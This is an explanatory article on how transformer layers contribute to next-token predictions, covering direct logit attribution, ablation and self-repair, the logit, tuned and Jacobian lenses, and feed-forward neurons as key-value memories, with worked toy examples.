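# Which transformer layers shape next-token predictions, and how weighting the layers changes an explanation

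## How a transformer adds up its layers to predict a token

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. It processes the text through a stack of layers, often several dozen. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 96. Each layer adds to a running total, and the model computes its prediction from that total.

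Finding out how much each layer contributed to a prediction is harder than it looks, even though the layers work by addition. Researchers measure a layer's share in several ways, which capture different things and can rank the same model's layers differently. Doing the addition by hand helps show why.

### One token on its way through the model

Given the prompt "The capital of France is", a transformer predicts the next token from the position of the last token, "is". It first looks up that token's row in the embedding matrix, a table with one row of numbers for every token in the vocabulary. This row, called the embedding, is the starting value of a vector that *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the residual stream. The vector has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. Every token in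 the prompt has its own residual stream, and the model updates them all in parallel.

Each layer makes two additions to the residual stream. The first comes from attention, which brings in information from the current position and the ones before it. An attention sublayer has several heads. Each head scores these positions for relevance, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and takes a weighted sum of transformed copies of the positions' vectors. The sublayer then adds the results from all the heads to the residual stream. Only attention moves information between positions, so any information about France in the stream at "is" came through attention.

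The layer's other addition comes from its feed-forward network (FFN, also called an MLP), which works on each position separately. In the basic form that Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) give in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, the FFN multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function *g* to each resulting number, and multiplies by another matrix to get back to the width of the stream:

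$$\text{FFN}(x) = g(x W_{\text{in}})\, W_{\text{out}}$$

Many newer models use a gated variant, such as the one in *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026), but its output enters the stream in the same way. In modern models each sublayer works from a normalised copy of the stream, while the stream itself keeps its original scale. No sublayer overwrites the stream, so, as Elhage and colleagues point out, information stays there unless a later layer cancels it by adding its negative.

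Write $x_0$ for the embedding, $a_l$ for the attention output of layer $l$, and $m_l$ for its FFN output. After $L$ layers the residual stream is

$$x_L = x_0 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} a_l + \sum_{l=1}^{L} m_l$$

To turn this vector into a prediction, the model first rescales it with the final normalisation. The unembedding, a matrix with one column per vocabulary token, then converts it into one score per token, called a logit. The softmax exponentiates the logits and divides each result by the sum of the results, which gives each token's probability.

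### Splitting a logit into its parts

The unembedding is linear, so it treats a sum of vectors as the sum of what it does to each. The normalisation is the only obstacle. In the common version, RMSNorm, the model divides the vector by its root mean square, $\sigma = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\sum_i x_i^2}$ for a stream of $d$ entries, and multiplies each entry by a learned gain. The divisor $\sigma$ depends on the whole stream, which means that no component's share is independent of the others. For one particular prompt, though, $\sigma$ is just a number. Hold it at the value it took, fold the gain into the unembedding column $u_v$ of token $v$, and the logit splits exactly:

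$$\text{logit}_v = \frac{1}{\sigma}\left( x_0 \cdot u_v + \sum_{l} a_l \cdot u_v + \sum_{l} m_l \cdot u_v \right)$$

Each term is the direct contribution of one component, which is the amount its output adds to the token's logit without passing through any later layer. Older models use LayerNorm, which also subtracts the mean and adds a learned bias, but their logits can still be split this way with one extra constant term. Researchers call this method direct logit attribution, and *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) presents it as a measure of a component's direct effect on the output.

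Published versions of the formula leave out different parts. Ferrando and colleagues include the embedding but drop the final normalisation. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) do the reverse in *The Hydra Effect*. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) give a complete version for the difference between two tokens' logits and call it an "accounting identity". The equation holds for any model of this design, whatever the model is doing, so the fact that the terms add up correctly is no evidence that anyone has understood the computation.

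The formula also gives every layer's output the same coefficient, one. *Loopback Transformer* (Ouyang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) compares this standard arrangement with newer designs in which the model learns the coefficients. One such design, hyper-connections, keeps several residual streams in parallel and mixes them with learned weights. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model family that uses a constrained form of it. The final vector can still be traced back to a sum of layer outputs, but the model sets the weight on each output, and that weight can change from prompt to prompt. A standard transformer has no such weights, so an explanation that multiplies one layer's output by 0.3 and another's by 2 differs from the model's own sum and needs a reason for the change.

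It also matters what the weights multiply. The stream *after* layer 2 already contains the output of layer 1. If $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ are the total outputs of the two layers, averaging the two successive states with weights $\rho$ and $1-\rho$ gives

$$\rho\,(x_0 + \delta_1) + (1-\rho)(x_0 + \delta_1 + \delta_2) = x_0 + \delta_1 + (1-\rho)\,\delta_2$$

Layer 1 keeps a coefficient of one whatever $\rho$ is, and only layer 2's coefficient shrinks. Ouyang and colleagues use this calculation to argue for weighting the separate updates, and it also applies to weighting layers to explain a model.

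### A model small enough to check

Suppose a model has two layers, a residual stream of two numbers, and a vocabulary of three tokens: "Paris", "Rome" and "the". Their unembedding columns are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 1), and all gains are one. The outputs in the table below are invented, and the table's last three columns give their direct contributions to the logits.

| Component | Output | Stream afterwards | Paris | Rome | the |
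|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (1, 2) | (1, 2) | +0.2 | +0.4 | +0.2 |
| Attention, layer 1 | (1, 0) | (2, 2) | +0.2 | 0.0 | −0.2 |
| FFN, layer 1 | (6, −1) | (8, 1) | +1.2 | −0.2 | −1.4 |
| Attention, layer 2 | (2, 1) | (10, 2) | +0.4 | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| FFN, layer 2 | (−3, −1) | (7, 1) | −0.6 | −0.2 | +0.4 |
| Sum | (7, 1) | | 1.4 | 0.2 | −1.2 |

The final stream is (7, 1), so $\sigma = \sqrt{(49+1)/2} = 5$. The FFN of layer 1 added 6 to the coordinate that "Paris" uses, so it contributes 6/5 = 1.2 to the "Paris" logit. The FFN of layer 2 subtracts half of that. The softmax turns the three logits into probabilities of about 0.73, 0.22 and 0.05.

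Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a single column of this table can be misleading. The FFN of layer 2 lowers "Paris" by 0.6, but it also lowers "Rome" by 0.2, so the lead of "Paris" over "Rome" shrinks by only 0.4. For this reason, Gao and Gao use the difference between two logits, and McGrath and colleagues first subtract the average logit over the vocabulary.

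Keeping the scale fixed can also misstate a component's effect. If we delete the FFN of layer 2, the stream ends at (10, 2). With $\sigma$ still at 5, the logit of "Paris" rises from 1.4 to 2.0, as the table predicts. But the model would recompute $\sigma$ for the new vector and get about 7.2, which gives a logit of 1.39, slightly below the original. So removing a component that seemed to lower the logit by 0.6 barely changes it. The effect is extreme here because a single output makes up so much of a two-number stream. With dozens of layers, one output is usually a smaller share of the total, so the rescaling should matter less. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) deals with the problem by changing only the direct path from a component to the output and comparing two sets of logits, both computed after normalisation.

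### What "most information" can mean

People often ask which layer holds the most information about the next token. The question has at least three readings.

Researchers use a lens to find the layer from which onwards the next token can be decoded from the running total. A lens is a method that turns an intermediate vector into scores over the vocabulary. Direct contributions show which layer pushes the logits towards the token. Total effects show which layer the prediction depends on. A total effect is the change in the final prediction when someone removes or alters a layer's output and lets all later layers respond. Removing an output, or replacing it with a neutral value, is called ablation.

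Nothing forces the three answers to agree. Consider another invented model, this time with four layers and three coordinates in its stream. "Paris" takes its score from the first coordinate and "Rome" from the second. No token uses the third. The embedding puts 3 in the "Rome" coordinate, and attention adds nothing. The FFN of layer 1 writes a 4 in the unused third coordinate, as a sort of note that the text concerns France. The FFNs of layers 2, 3 and 4 each add 2 to the "Paris" coordinate if they find that 4, and add nothing if they do not. (The normalisation divides every score by the same positive number, so it cannot change which token leads.)

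"Paris" starts with a score of 0, against 3 for "Rome". Its score rises to 2 after layer 2, 4 after layer 3 and 6 after layer 4. Decoding the stream at each depth puts "Paris" ahead from layer 3 onwards, which may suggest that layer 3 determines the prediction. Layers 2, 3 and 4 each contribute 2 directly, while layer 1 contributes exactly zero because the unembedding can read nothing from its output. Removing any one of layers 2, 3 and 4 leaves "Paris" ahead by 4 to 3, but removing layer 1's FFN reduces the score for "Paris" to 0 and changes the prediction to "Rome". Layer 1 therefore has the largest total effect of any layer in the model.

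Real models have room for such notes. Elhage and colleagues found that embeddings and unembeddings mostly use a fairly small fraction of the stream's dimensions, which leaves the rest free for layers to pass information to one another. Direct contributions don't include this indirect influence. Gao and Gao point out that direct accounting credits each part of a logit to the last component that wrote it, which may be far from its source. For example, the FFN that processes "France" makes no direct contribution at "is", because its output can get there only through attention in a later layer.

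### When later layers respond

McGrath and colleagues define the difference using terms from causal inference. A component's total effect is the new logit minus the original one after one replaces the component's output and lets everything downstream recompute. Removing a helpful component therefore has a negative effect, even though the component's direct contribution is positive. The direct effect is the change in the logit when one makes the same replacement but holds every other component at its output from the undisturbed run. The indirect effect is the change when the component keeps its original output and the others take the values they would have had after the replacement.

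With $\sigma$ fixed and the replacement set to zero, the direct effect is the direct contribution with its sign reversed. The total effect can be larger, as it is for layer 1 in the four-layer model, or smaller. In the two-layer model, for example, the second FFN might have written −3 in the "Paris" coordinate only because the first had written 6 there, and would otherwise have written 0. Removing the first FFN would then take away its direct contribution of 1.2 but add back 0.6, because the second FFN would no longer subtract anything. At a fixed scale, the total loss would be 0.6, half of what you would expect from the table of direct contributions.

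The compensation can be complete. McGrath and colleagues consider a component with output $x$, which equals some input $u$ in the undisturbed run, and a final result $y = x + f$, where $f$ is the response of a later component. If $f = -x$, the later component erases whatever the earlier one wrote, and $y$ is zero with or without it. If instead $f$ is zero when $x = u$ but becomes $u$ when $x$ is removed, the later component acts as a backup and $y$ equals $u$ either way. They call this second case self-repair. In both cases $x$ has a direct contribution of $u$ and a total effect of zero, but the contribution reaches the output only under self-repair. The two cases can't be distinguished from an ablation result alone. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) adds that the indirect effect can outweigh the direct one, giving the total effect the opposite sign from the direct effect.

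### Comparing two predictions

So far the comparisons have concerned one token's logit, or two. To judge whether an explanation reproduces a model's whole prediction, one needs a distance between two probability distributions over the vocabulary. The Hellinger distance is one choice. For distributions $P$ and $Q$ that give token $i$ the probabilities $p_i$ and $q_i$, it is

$$H(P,Q) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} \sqrt{\sum_i \left(\sqrt{p_i} - \sqrt{q_i}\right)^2}$$

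This is the straight-line distance between the two lists of square roots, divided by $\sqrt{2}$ so that its maximum is 1. It equals 0 only when the distributions are identical, and it reaches 1 when they have no token in common. Lebret and Collobert (2013), in *Word Embeddings through Hellinger PCA*, chose it for comparing word distributions because it is simple and symmetric. The value of the more common Kullback–Leibler divergence depends on which distribution comes first. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a small Kullback–Leibler divergence implies a small Hellinger distance.

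Suppose a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.64 and "Rome" 0.36, and an explanation of the model gives them 0.36 and 0.64. The square roots are 0.8 and 0.6 for the model, and 0.6 and 0.8 for the explanation. The roots differ by 0.2 for each token, so the squared differences add up to 0.08, and the distance is $\sqrt{0.08}/\sqrt{2} = 0.2$.

The explanation picked the wrong city even though the distance was only 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the model had given "Paris" 0.9 and the other city 0.1, and the explanation had given them 0.6 and 0.4, the distance would have been larger, about 0.26, even though "Paris" ranked first in both. The Hellinger distance measures how far probability has moved across the vocabulary, so one has to check separately whether the top token has changed.

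## Decoding the prediction at each depth

The residual stream has the same width after every layer, so one can decode it at any depth as if the model ended there. Doing this after each layer gives a record of how the prediction develops. A reading after layer $k$ covers the embedding and the outputs of layers 1 to $k$ together. (Researchers also decode the output of a single FFN, which answers a different question.)

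For any vector $z$ of the stream's width, the final normalisation and the unembedding give token $v$ the score

$$s_v(z) = \frac{z \cdot u_v}{\sigma(z)}$$

where $u_v$ is the token's unembedding column, as before, and $\sigma$ is now computed from $z$. If $z$ is the final stream $x_L$, the result is the model's own prediction. When only $x_k$ is available, each lens puts a different vector in place of $z$.

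### The logit lens

The simplest choice is $z = x_k$. In *interpreting GPT*, nostalgebraist (2020) tried this on GPT-2 and called it the logit lens. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky et al., 2023) points out that the logit lens amounts to setting the later layers' outputs to zero, since the final stream is $x_k$ plus those outputs.

In the invented two-layer model, the stream is (1, 2) at the start, (8, 1) after layer 1 and (7, 1) after layer 2. At the start, the logit lens gives "Rome" a probability of 0.48 and "Paris" 0.26. "Paris" leads with 0.73 after layer 1 and stays at 0.73 after layer 2. Layer 2's attention raises the "Paris" logit by 0.4 and its FFN lowers it by 0.6, but the readings don't show these changes because they partly cancel and the normalisation offsets the rest.

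nostalgebraist ran the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, on part of the abstract of the GPT-3 paper and printed the top token at a series of depths. The earliest top tokens were sometimes nonsense and sometimes words of roughly the right kind. By the middle layers, the eventual top token usually ranked near the top, and the later layers mostly reordered the candidates. But some predictions changed late. After "model with 175", the early top token was "million", but the final one was a comma (the abstract continues with "billion"). In another prompt, which repeated the phrase "when people say plasma", the model predicted the second "plasma" correctly, but the word ranked far down until the last few layers.

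The transformer architecture does not guarantee that the logit lens will work. A model could rotate the residual stream at every layer and undo the rotations before the end, which would leave its predictions unchanged but make every intermediate reading look like noise. nostalgebraist offers two reasons why GPT-2 does not do this. Each layer adds to the stream, which makes it easy to keep the same coordinates throughout, and weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, favours many small steps over one big one.

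The logit lens fails on some other models. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, Belrose and colleagues found that for more than half of the layers, its top token was often the input token. They also measured a systematic bias by averaging the lens's probabilities over many positions and comparing them with the model's final probabilities, averaged in the same way. The two averages would match if early predictions were only vaguer than the final ones. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, they differed by 4 to 5 bits of Kullback–Leibler divergence in most layers. For comparison, the final outputs of the Pythia models with 160 million and 12 billion parameters differed by 0.0068 bits.

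If the logit lens ranks a token first after layer $k$, the stream already favours that token in the form the unembedding reads, and the model would output it if the remaining layers added nothing. A low rank for the correct token is much weaker evidence, because the stream may hold the information in another form. In the invented four-layer model, for example, the logit lens cannot detect layer 1's note about France.

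### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues suspect two causes behind the failures. The outputs of later layers do not average to zero, so leaving them out can hand the unembedding a vector unlike any that it meets in normal use. The coordinates also drift: the stream's numbers vary together in different patterns at different depths, and a few very large entries appear at some layers and not at others. Their tuned lens corrects for both with a matrix $A_k$ and a constant vector $b_k$ for each layer:

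$$z = A_k x_k + b_k$$

To train it, they freeze the model and start each $A_k$ as the identity matrix, so the lens begins as a logit lens. They run text through the model, record the stream at layer $k$ and the model's final distribution, and adjust $A_k$ and $b_k$ to reduce the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between that distribution and the lens's own. Training took 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each. The trained lens had much less bias than the logit lens and predicted text better across the models they tried.

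A reading is the best prediction that training could find from the stream at a given depth, using a map of this simple form. The software's documentation, *Tuned Lens*, describes it more broadly as the best prediction that one can make from the stream at that depth. A good reading after layer $k$ shows that the stream contains enough information to predict the model's output, but not that the model has already computed that output.

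In the four-layer model, the stream after layer 1 is (0, 3, 4), with 0 for "Paris", 3 for "Rome", and 4 in the third coordinate, which marks France. Suppose $A_1$ copies every coordinate and adds 1.5 times the third to the first. It then maps (0, 3, 4) to (6, 3, 4), which is exactly the final stream. On prompts unrelated to France, the third coordinate is 0, so the map changes nothing, which is also correct. The tuned lens would therefore decode "Paris" after layer 1, before the three remaining FFNs have added anything to the "Paris" coordinate, because the trained map already adds what they would add.

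Belrose and colleagues trained their lens to match the model's own output rather than the true next token. A lens trained on the true token could learn facts about language that the model never learned, and training on the model's output does not reward this. But that output also depends on layers $k+1$ to $L$, so the lens can still learn to predict their effect.

They also checked whether the lens depends on the same features as the model. They found the directions in the stream that most affected the lens's output and deleted them from the model's stream, which tended to have a disproportionate effect on the model's output too. This is good evidence that the lens reads something the model uses, but it doesn't show when the model uses it. The map in the example would pass the test, because deleting the third coordinate changes both the lens's output and the model's answer.

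### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, take the map from the model's own later layers instead of training one. They ask how the final stream would change if someone nudged the stream at layer $k$. The answer is a matrix of derivatives called the Jacobian, with one entry for the effect of each number in the earlier vector on each number in the later one. Their Jacobian lens, or J-lens, uses the average of this matrix:

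$$J_k = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial x_{L,t'}}{\partial x_{k,t}}\right], \qquad z = J_k x_k$$

Here $t$ is the position of the nudge and $t'$ is the position where its effect is measured. The average covers many prompts, all positions $t$, and every $t'$ from $t$ onwards, so it includes effects on later tokens. To compute it, one runs the model on each prompt, backpropagates from each entry of the final stream to the stream at layer $k$, and averages the results. Gurnee and colleagues used 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each. If $J_k$ were the identity matrix, the J-lens would be the same as the logit lens.

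A Jacobian from one prompt mixes the model's general tendencies with its behavior in that prompt. Averaging across many contexts picks out the words that the stream generally tends to make the model produce at some point, so a clear reading after layer $k$ may be unrelated to the next token. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from Anthropic, was instructed to concentrate on evaluating 3² − 2 while copying an unrelated sentence. When it was partway through the word "crookedly", the top readings included "arithmetic" in earlier layers, then "nine", then "seven", and switched to the rest of the word only in the final layers.

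The J-lens can also decode information before the model has used it. If each of the last three FFNs in the four-layer model added half of the third coordinate's value, $J_1$ would be the same matrix as the tuned lens's $A_1$. The two lenses differ when a feature accompanies an outcome without causing it. Suppose a fourth coordinate also took a high value on prompts about France, but no later layer read it. A tuned lens could use that coordinate to predict "Paris", but the J-lens would not, because nudging it would not change the "Paris" coordinate of the final stream.

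Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on six sets of prompts that require the model to compute a known intermediate word, which is neither in the prompt nor the answer itself. The J-lens recovered these words best on every set, and the tuned lens came last. On a two-step question whose answer was "red", the J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red", while the tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of the way through the model. On two-step questions, deleting the J-lens direction for the intermediate word disturbed the model's output about twice as much as deleting either other lens's direction for it.

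The order reverses when the test is agreement with the model's final next-token distribution. The tuned lens agrees best at every depth, and the J-lens does worse than even the logit lens through most of the network. The J-lens's accuracy on the next token stays near zero through most of the early layers, rises slowly from about 38% of the way through the network, and jumps in the last few layers. Gurnee and colleagues regard this as a strength because they want to find intermediate steps. But their comparison favours a lens built for that purpose. In two of the six sets, the next token was only a full stop or a line break, so a lens that predicted it well was likely to miss the intermediate word. Studying when a next-token prediction forms requires the logit lens or the tuned lens, though each has its own faults.

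In the first third of the model, no two lenses agreed, and the J-lens readings were mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues say they don't know whether those layers lack the kind of content the J-lens is meant to detect or whether the lens fails to detect it. The J-lens is also limited to concepts with single-token names.

### When the final token first appears

Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, 2025) used tuned lenses to follow predictions through GPT2-XL (48 layers) and Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B (32 layers each). They cut Wikipedia paragraphs at random points, had each model predict the next token, and sorted the top token at every layer by how common it is in Wikipedia.

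In Pythia-6.9B, the top prediction decoded after layer 1 was one of the ten most common tokens for more than 75% of prompts, but those tokens made up only about a third of the final predictions. The model replaced almost 80% of these early predictions by the final layer. It replaced nearly all the early predictions that came from outside the 1,000 most common tokens. Gupta and colleagues describe the process as guessing and then refining, with common words as the safest guess before the model has gathered much context.

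They also recorded the first layer at which the model's final prediction ranked first. The table gives approximate averages for two of the models. For the factual answers, they counted only cases the model got right.

| Type of final token | Pythia-6.9B | Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner, such as "the" | layer 5 | layer 5 |
| Noun, verb or adjective | layer 20 | layer 20 |
| One-token factual answer | layer 15 | layer 20 |
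| First token of a longer factual answer | layer 25 | layer 25 |

Once the first token of a multi-token answer is in the text, the remaining tokens become the top-ranked prediction at earlier layers. For three-token answers in Pythia-6.9B, this happened at about layer 27 for the first token, layer 20 for the second and layer 12 for the third.

The early run of common tokens could be an artefact of the lens. With the logit lens, Gupta and colleagues saw the opposite pattern, with tokens outside the 1,000 most common dominating the early layers. They attribute this to the logit lens's poor decoding at those depths, since most tokens in the vocabulary are rare and a meaningless reading will usually produce a rare one. They support the tuned lens with two checks. The average probability it gives each token over many prompts matches the model's final average. And when they retrained it with the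 influence of "the" on the training loss cut by a factor of 1,000, "the" was still the second most frequent top prediction in the early layers.

A finding by Gurnee and colleagues makes me-too agreement between these checks less reassuring than it looks.

In the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, the tuned lens's matrix was almost the identity, and the lens's whole advantage over the logit lens came from $b_k$, the constant it adds on every prompt. A lens that ignored the prompt and always returned the model's average distribution would pass the first check and rank common tokens first. The second check makes a quirk of the training loss a less likely explanation, but it does not separate the constant from what the layers have written. Sonnet 4.5 may differ from the models that Gupta and colleagues studied, but repeating their readings with $b_k$ removed would help show how much the constant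 contributed.

The early appearance of determiners needs similar care. A lens that ranks "the" first after nearly every early layer will be right whenever the final token happens to be "the". Gupta and colleagues also recorded the layer after which the final token stayed in first place through the remaining layers, and function words still settled earliest. However, a default guess that happens to be correct also counts as an early prediction on that measure.

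One of their experiments avoids the problem because it needs no lens. They took the residual stream at one layer from a sentiment question, whose answer is "positive" or "negative", and substituted it at the same layer while the model was answering a multiple-choice question. Pythia-6.9B still answered A, B, C or D after a substitution in the early layers, but answered "positive" or "negative" after one in the later layers. The change came at about the depth where the tuned lens first showed the valid options filling the top ranks. The lens also located the change correctly in GPT2-XL and Llama2-7B, but placed it too late in Llama3-8B.

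### Three phases

Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, trained tuned lenses on eight models from the Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. For each layer, they found the directions in the stream that the lens corrects most strongly and measured how closely they align with the corresponding directions at the next layer. The alignment rises in the early layers, stays high through the middle and falls towards the end. They used the two bends in this curve to divide the model into phases. The table shows how often each lens's top token matched the model's final prediction.

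| Phase | Average share of layers | Tuned lens | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 20% | 20% rising to 35% | about 1% |
| Middle | 59% | rising to about 56% | 3–10% |
| Late | 21% | still rising | 30–50% |

The starting figure is uncertain, because Lombardo and colleagues also give 28–33% for layer 1 alone. A lens that returned the same token on every prompt would score lower than either number. "The", for instance, makes up only 4–5% of the Wikipedia text that Gupta and colleagues used. So even if the constant explains many of the early readings, the stream after layer 1 already contains some useful information about the next token, part of which the current token alone would provide.

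Lombardo and colleagues interpret the early phase as putting a set of candidates into the stream, the middle phase as raising one above the others, and the late phase as writing that candidate in the form that the unembedding reads. In deeper models, the middle phase takes up most of the extra layers. In the early phase, the FFN outputs in Qwen2.5 were 2.4 to 3.2 times as long as the attention outputs, while in OLMo2 the two were closer in length. The lengths were more balanced in the middle phase, and the FFN outputs were longer in both families in the late phase. The length of an output does not measure how much it changed any particular logit.

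The number of phases depends partly on the method, which looks for one bend in each half of the curve and so always divides a model into three. Researchers who ran experiments that delete layers have divided models into four stages. But Lombardo and colleagues checked that a curve with a single broad peak fits the data well, and the bends fell in similar places across the models. They acknowledge that their evidence is correlational, since they did not alter the models to test what each phase does.

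### Why late layers decode so well

All these studies found the final token easier to decode in later layers, but this does not show that later layers contribute more to the prediction, because each reading includes everything that earlier layers wrote and later ones did not cancel. After the last layer, the logit lens reading is the model's own output, so it would match the prediction even if that layer wrote nothing. In the four-layer model, "Paris" would still lead after layer 4 without that layer's output.

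Subtracting one reading from the next comes closer to isolating a layer. For the logit lens, the difference between $x_k$ and $x_{k-1}$ is exactly what layer $k$ wrote, which we can call $\delta_k$, although the normalisation still rescales the two readings differently. With a tuned lens, the map changes from layer to layer as well, so the difference between the decoded vectors is

$$A_k\,\delta_k + (A_k - A_{k-1})\,x_{k-1} + (b_k - b_{k-1})$$

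Only the first term contains the layer's output. The other two come from switching to a different lens, and they can make a layer look more or less important than it is.

Accumulation explains only part of what happens in the late layers. Lombardo and colleagues found that layer outputs became up to ten times larger in the late phase and concentrated on fewer directions. These layers therefore add a lot to the stream, though much of it may repeat information already there. During the middle phase, the tuned lens's rate of ranking the final token first rose to about 56%, while the logit lens's rate reached at most 10%. This gap may arise because late layers convert an existing answer into the form that the unembedding uses, or because the tuned lens predicts the results of work the late layers have yet to do. Decoding alone cannot separate these two explanations.

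## What each feed-forward network adds to the logits

Decoding a single FFN's output, rather than the whole residual stream, separates what that FFN added from everything before it. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) point out in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* that FFNs hold about two thirds of a typical transformer's parameters. Each FFN's output can be split further into thousands of smaller pieces, each of which contributes directly to every logit.

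### One neuron at a time

In the basic FFN formula, $g(x W_{\text{in}})\, W_{\text{out}}$, write $k_i$ for column $i$ of $W_{\text{in}}$ and $v_i$ for row $i$ of $W_{\text{out}}$. Together they make up one neuron. The dot product of $x$ with $k_i$, passed through $g$, is the neuron's activation $m_i$, and the FFN's output is

$$\text{FFN}(x) = \sum_i m_i v_i, \qquad m_i = g(x \cdot k_i)$$

The vectors $v_i$, called value vectors, are fixed after training. Only the activations change from prompt to prompt, so an FFN with 4,096 neurons always outputs a weighted sum of the same 4,096 vectors. Some models also add a bias vector, which is the same for every prompt and doesn't belong to any neuron. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) includes this bias in its formula.

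In a gated FFN, each neuron has two input vectors, and its activation is the product of two numbers:

$$m_i = g(x \cdot k_i^{\text{gate}})\,(x \cdot k_i^{\text{in}})$$

This product can be strongly negative, and then the neuron writes its value vector with the sign reversed. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe such a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It raises the logit of the token "John" both on a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and on one about the author of the fourth Gospel. Its activations are negative on both prompts, so the tokens at the top of its value vector's list would misrepresent its effect.

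Taking the dot product with an unembedding column $u_v$ and dividing by the final scale $\sigma$ gives the FFN's direct contribution to the logit of token $v$:

$$c_v = \frac{1}{\sigma}\sum_i m_i\,(v_i \cdot u_v)$$

Any bias adds one more term. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022) calls $v_i \cdot u_v$ the static score, because it depends only on the model's weights, and $m_i$ the dynamic coefficient. The tokens with the highest static scores for a value vector can be listed without running the model, but finding the size and sign of $m_i$ requires running it on a prompt.

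In the invented two-layer model, the FFN of layer 1 wrote (6, −1). Suppose this FFN has two neurons, A and B. When $\sigma = 5$, their direct contributions are as follows.

| Neuron | Activation | Value vector | Output | Paris | Rome | the |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | (4, 1) | (8, 2) | +1.6 | +0.4 | −1.2 |
| B | 1 | (−2, −3) | (−2, −3) | −0.4 | −0.6 | −0.2 |
| Whole FFN | | | (6, −1) | +1.2 | −0.2 | −1.4 |

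### Why one logit is not enough

Neuron B is another case where a single column is misleading. It lowers the "Paris" logit by 0.4, but deleting it while keeping $\sigma$ at 5 reduces the probability of "Paris" from 0.73 to 0.70, because neuron B lowers the "Rome" logit by more.

In general, if an output adds $c_v$ to the logit of each token $v$, the softmax turns the old probabilities $p_v$ into

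$$p'_v = \frac{p_v\, e^{c_v}}{\sum_w p_w\, e^{c_w}}$$

The denominator is the average of $e^{c_w}$ under the old probabilities. A token becomes more likely only if its $e^{c_v}$ is above this average. Geva and colleagues (2022) treat a positive contribution as raising a token's probability and a negative one as lowering it, but this is reliable only when the average is close to 1.

For the ratio of two probabilities, the denominator cancels:

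$$\frac{p'_a}{p'_b} = \frac{p_a}{p_b}\, e^{\,c_a - c_b}$$

So neuron B multiplies the odds of "Paris" over "Rome" by $e^{0.2}$, or about 1.22, regardless of its effect on other tokens. The log of the final odds is the sum of such logit differences over the embedding, the attention outputs and the FFN outputs, so we can split it between layers just as we would a single logit.

The drawback is that someone has to choose the second token, and the result depends on the choice. Neuron B favours "Paris" over "Rome" by 0.2, but it also favours "the" over "Paris" by 0.2. Comparing "Paris" with "Rome" measures the neuron's effect on which city the model picks, while comparing it with "the" measures the effect on whether the model names a city at all. Subtracting the average logit over the vocabulary, as McGrath and colleagues did, avoids the choice, but that average covers tens of thousands of tokens,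 nearly all of them very unlikely to come next.

### The first readings of value vectors

Geva and colleagues proposed in 2020 that an FFN works like a lookup table. The vector $k_i$ is a key that detects a pattern in the text, and $v_i$ is the value the FFN writes when that pattern is present. They studied a 16-layer model with 4,096 neurons per layer, trained on Wikipedia articles.

To test the keys, they sampled 10 neurons from each layer and found the 25 pieces of training text that activated each one most. Graduate students who read these texts found at least one recurring pattern for every neuron. In layers 1 to 9, most patterns were superficial, such as texts ending in the same word. In layers 10 to 16, the patterns more often concerned a topic, such as television shows.

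"Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories" decoded all 65,536 value vectors with the unembedding, then checked whether each vector's top token matched the next word in the text that most activated its neuron. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10. From layer 11 on, the match rate rose quickly to 3.5%.

Geva and colleagues compare this with 0.0004% for a random token. That baseline is easy to beat, because some words are far more common than others. "The" alone makes up several percent of Wikipedia text, so value vectors that all ranked "the" first might have matched about as often. A fairer baseline would have paired each key with the value vector of a different neuron. Some individual neurons give stronger evidence. One value vector in layer 15 has "part" as its top token, and "part" was the next word in 92% of the 50 texts that activated that neuron most. Such neurons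 seem to be a minority, though. Of the 100 value vectors that put the most probability on a single token, only 46 had a top token that matched the next word in at least one of their 50 texts. Of the same 100, 97 came from layers 11 to 16.

Agreement may be low in the early layers because their neurons do something other than predict the next token, or because they write in coordinates that the unembedding cannot decode. Geva and colleagues' method assumes that the layers and the unembedding share coordinates, an assumption they called naive.

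### Most FFN outputs are compromises

Geva and colleagues then ran the model on 4,000 new pieces of text to see how the neurons combine. Between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons were active at a time. In every layer, the top token of the FFN's whole output differed from the top token of every value vector in about 68% or more of cases. In many of the remaining cases, the text was very short or the next token was a common word like "the" or "of".

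A sum of vectors can rank a token first even if none of the vectors does. Suppose one vector gives "Paris" a score of 3, "Rome" 2 and "Lyon" 0, and another gives them 0, 2 and 3. Their sum gives "Rome" 4 and the other two 3 each.

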